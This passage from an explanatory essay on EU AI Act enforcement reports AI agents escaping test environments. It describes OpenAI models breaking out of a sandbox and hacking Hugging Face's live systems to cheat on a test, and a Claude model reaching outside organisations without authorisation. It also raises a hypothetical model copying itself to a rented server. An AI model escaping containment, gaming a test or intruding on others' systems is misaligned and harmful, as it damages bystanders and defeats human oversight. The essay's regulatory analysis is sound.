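Members of Parliament signed this time, whereas in 2023 Parliament's negotiators were bargaining with the governments that the scientists were trying to persuade. Hinton, who signed two of the 2023 letters, is not among the signatories that CERNAI names.

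### The agents that left their tests

The letter came out in the same month as the first documented case of an AI agent escaping from a test and attacking another company. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had broken out of a secure test environment. The models used a previously unknown flaw in another firm's software to reach the internet, according to Stan, and then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. They did this to cheat on the test.

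Anthropic disclosed a similar problem. One of its Claude models reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

Experts told Soares that the OpenAI case illustrated both loss of control and the use of models for cyberattacks. The case also closely fits the October 2023 paper's warning about badly chosen rewards, because the models broke into a company to improve their test score.

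Other parts of the paper's argument got less support. Stan and Soares describe models that cheated, but do not report that either model resisted being switched off, copied itself or tried to gain lasting power. The attack probably still meets the code's definition of loss of control, because OpenAI had plainly failed to direct its models, though only temporarily.

The incidents also weakened Mensch's comparison of foundation models to a programming language, since nobody told the OpenAI models to attack Hugging Face.

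### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

Many people found the Commission's first response slow. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which had backed rules for foundation models in 2023, told Soares that Europe had met the attack on Hugging Face with "silence". In the autumn Axel Voss, a German MEP from von der Leyen's own party, said that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such fast changes. Risto Uuk (2026) summarises his remarks in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, which Uuk writes for the Future of Life Institute.

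Virkkunen announced the first known step against OpenAI and Anthropic on 14 October, at a summit in Dublin. She said the AI Office had sent them requests for information on security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control," she added, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which cites Euronews. Both companies had already given the office some material voluntarily, but officials judged these documents insufficient.

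The office may have started earlier. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies on 1 September about safety, security and copyright. No other account confirms this. If the report is right, the letters were probably a general round of questions, and the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed up on the incidents.

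In November the Commission asked the two companies for more. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which draws on the news site Rapporteur, officials wanted to know:

- how many incidents there had been;
- where the EU was affected;
- how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices since;
- what they made of reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

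The last question was much broader than the incidents. Several of the code's measures depend on reading a model's chain of thought, so officials were in effect asking whether those measures still work.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month. In the latest account, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, published on 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported that the decision could slip to January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Neither company had commented when Bloomberg published.

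A formal investigation would be the Commission's first serious use of the powers that Bengio and Russell had asked it to use. It would come about five months after the attack on Hugging Face, which is quick for EU enforcement, but AI companies can release several new models in that time.

### More appeals in the autumn

While the Commission waited for answers, two groups of signatories wrote to Europe's national leaders with different priorities. The first letter, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), came out on 15 October, the day after Virkkunen's speech in Dublin. In it, a coalition of European entrepreneurs and scientists warned that Europe was falling behind its rivals in capital, computing power and the ability to build large companies. The first of the letter's five priorities was "Simplification over Suffocation".

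Scientists signed on both sides, as they had in 2023, but they probably disagreed less this time. Most of The54's priorities concern investment, talent and the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission could simplify rules for start-ups while investigating two large American developers. The two aims would compete mainly for political attention, and for money if the same budget had to pay for more inspectors.

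Russell signed the other letter, which was addressed to the European Council, the body in which the EU's heads of state and government meet. Its organisers were The Future Society, whose founder Nicolas Miailhe had co-written the Le Monde op-ed in 2023, and two other groups, CeSIA and Pour Demain. Two MEPs, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, also signed. They made three requests, according to Uuk:

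- The Commission should follow its information requests with every further step it needs, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.
- The EU should build the capacity to check what companies declare, such as the compute they use and the results of their evaluations.
- European leaders should support a Canadian proposal for an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

The request about checking is the most useful addition to the July letter. An official who sees only a company's own figures can judge whether its reasoning is consistent, but not whether the figures are true. Compute is a good first thing to check because cloud companies can confirm how much a developer used.

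The signatories also wrote about loss of control, which the appeals of November 2023 had avoided. They said capable AI systems had attacked European computer systems in "loss-of-control incidents". After a summer of such cases, the phrase was less controversial than it would have been in 2023. The claim about European systems is harder to assess, because the Commission was still asking in November where the EU had been affected.

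Politicians also returned to the question of who should pay for damage caused by AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Uuk and Brando Benifei discussed the gap the Commission left when it withdrew its proposed AI liability law. Some MEPs have proposed adding liability provisions to the Act itself.

The 2023 letters were about companies like the one in Brno, which chooses a model and signs a contract with its developer. Hugging Face was a bystander to OpenAI's test and had not agreed to anything. An organisation in that position has no contract to rely on. It would have to claim under national law, where it might need to prove that the developer was careless. The Act's main answer to the problem in 2023 was better documentation for customers, which does not help a bystander.

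### Whether the Act covers a model in testing

Both incidents happened during tests, which would complicate any investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development of a model before its provider puts it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3 also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers have disputed whether the Act covers these cases at all.

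On the narrow reading, the Act is a product-safety law whose duties apply only once a company puts something on the market. Researchers need room to build and test a model, discover that it is dangerous and throw it away without treating each failed version as a finished product. Developers are also supposed to find dangerous behaviour in isolated tests, and the threat of a fine might encourage them to test less or keep quiet about the results. If a model breaks into another company's computers, other laws apply, including those on computer crime and data protection.

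The broad reading starts from Article 55, where negotiators added risks from a model's "development" to those from its sale or use. The word would have little effect if nothing before release counted. Providers must also notify the Commission while they are still developing such a model, which would be odd if the law did not cover it until later. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that view, officials would be checking whether a company that sells advanced models had properly considered what those models might do while it tested them, rather than regulating the research itself.

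A defender of the narrow reading could answer that "development" refers to risks that arise in training and persist in use, such as a tendency to deceive that the model learned by accident. The word would then still have a purpose even if the company assessed those risks only once, shortly before release.

The exclusion in Article 2 does not cover testing "in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, as when a hospital tries out a diagnostic tool on real patients. Hugging Face's live systems were part of the real world, but OpenAI had intended to keep its test contained, so this exception fits an accidental escape badly.

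Much depends on which model a company was testing. Stan calls Sol OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling it when it escaped, the test was not work done before release, and the exclusion would not obviously apply to Sol. It could still apply to the second model. The two readings give these results:

| Model | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market, and the company tests it again | Covered | Covered |
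| Still in testing, and the company plans to sell it | Only the duty to notify applies before release | The company must also manage risks during development |
| Used only for the company's own research and never sold | Not covered | Probably not covered, unless the work is essential to a product or service for others |

The broad reading is stronger for a model on its way to the market, because it gives effect to the word that negotiators added and fits the early deadline for notification. It also matches the code, under which companies assess their models at intervals during training. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the safety chapter, so it would be awkward for them to argue that risks before release are outside the Commission's authority. But their signatures cannot extend the law, and only the EU's Court of Justice can decide what the law means.

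OpenAI could also object because the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, before the Commission had the power to fine anyone. The duty to manage risks, however, had applied since August 2025. Officials could avoid much of this argument by focusing on what the companies did after 2 August, including the changes to their safety practices that the Commission asked about in November.

The Commission has much less legal basis to act if a company never sells the model. Under its guidelines, the duties can apply only if the model's internal use is essential to a product or service for others. That might cover a model that writes most of the code for a commercial chatbot, but probably not one used only to test ideas for future models. Under a recital, the duties should not apply to purely internal use that is not essential to such a product or service and does not affect people's rights.

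Suppose the Utrecht developer trains a successor to Heron, decides it is too dangerous to sell and uses it for a year to run experiments. If the successor copies itself to a rented server, people outside the company face the same danger as from a model on sale. On the narrow reading, the company had no duty under the Act to prevent this. On the broad reading, it might have had one if officials could show that the experiments were essential to one of its products or that it had once planned to sell the successor. The company would hold nearly all the evidence on both points.
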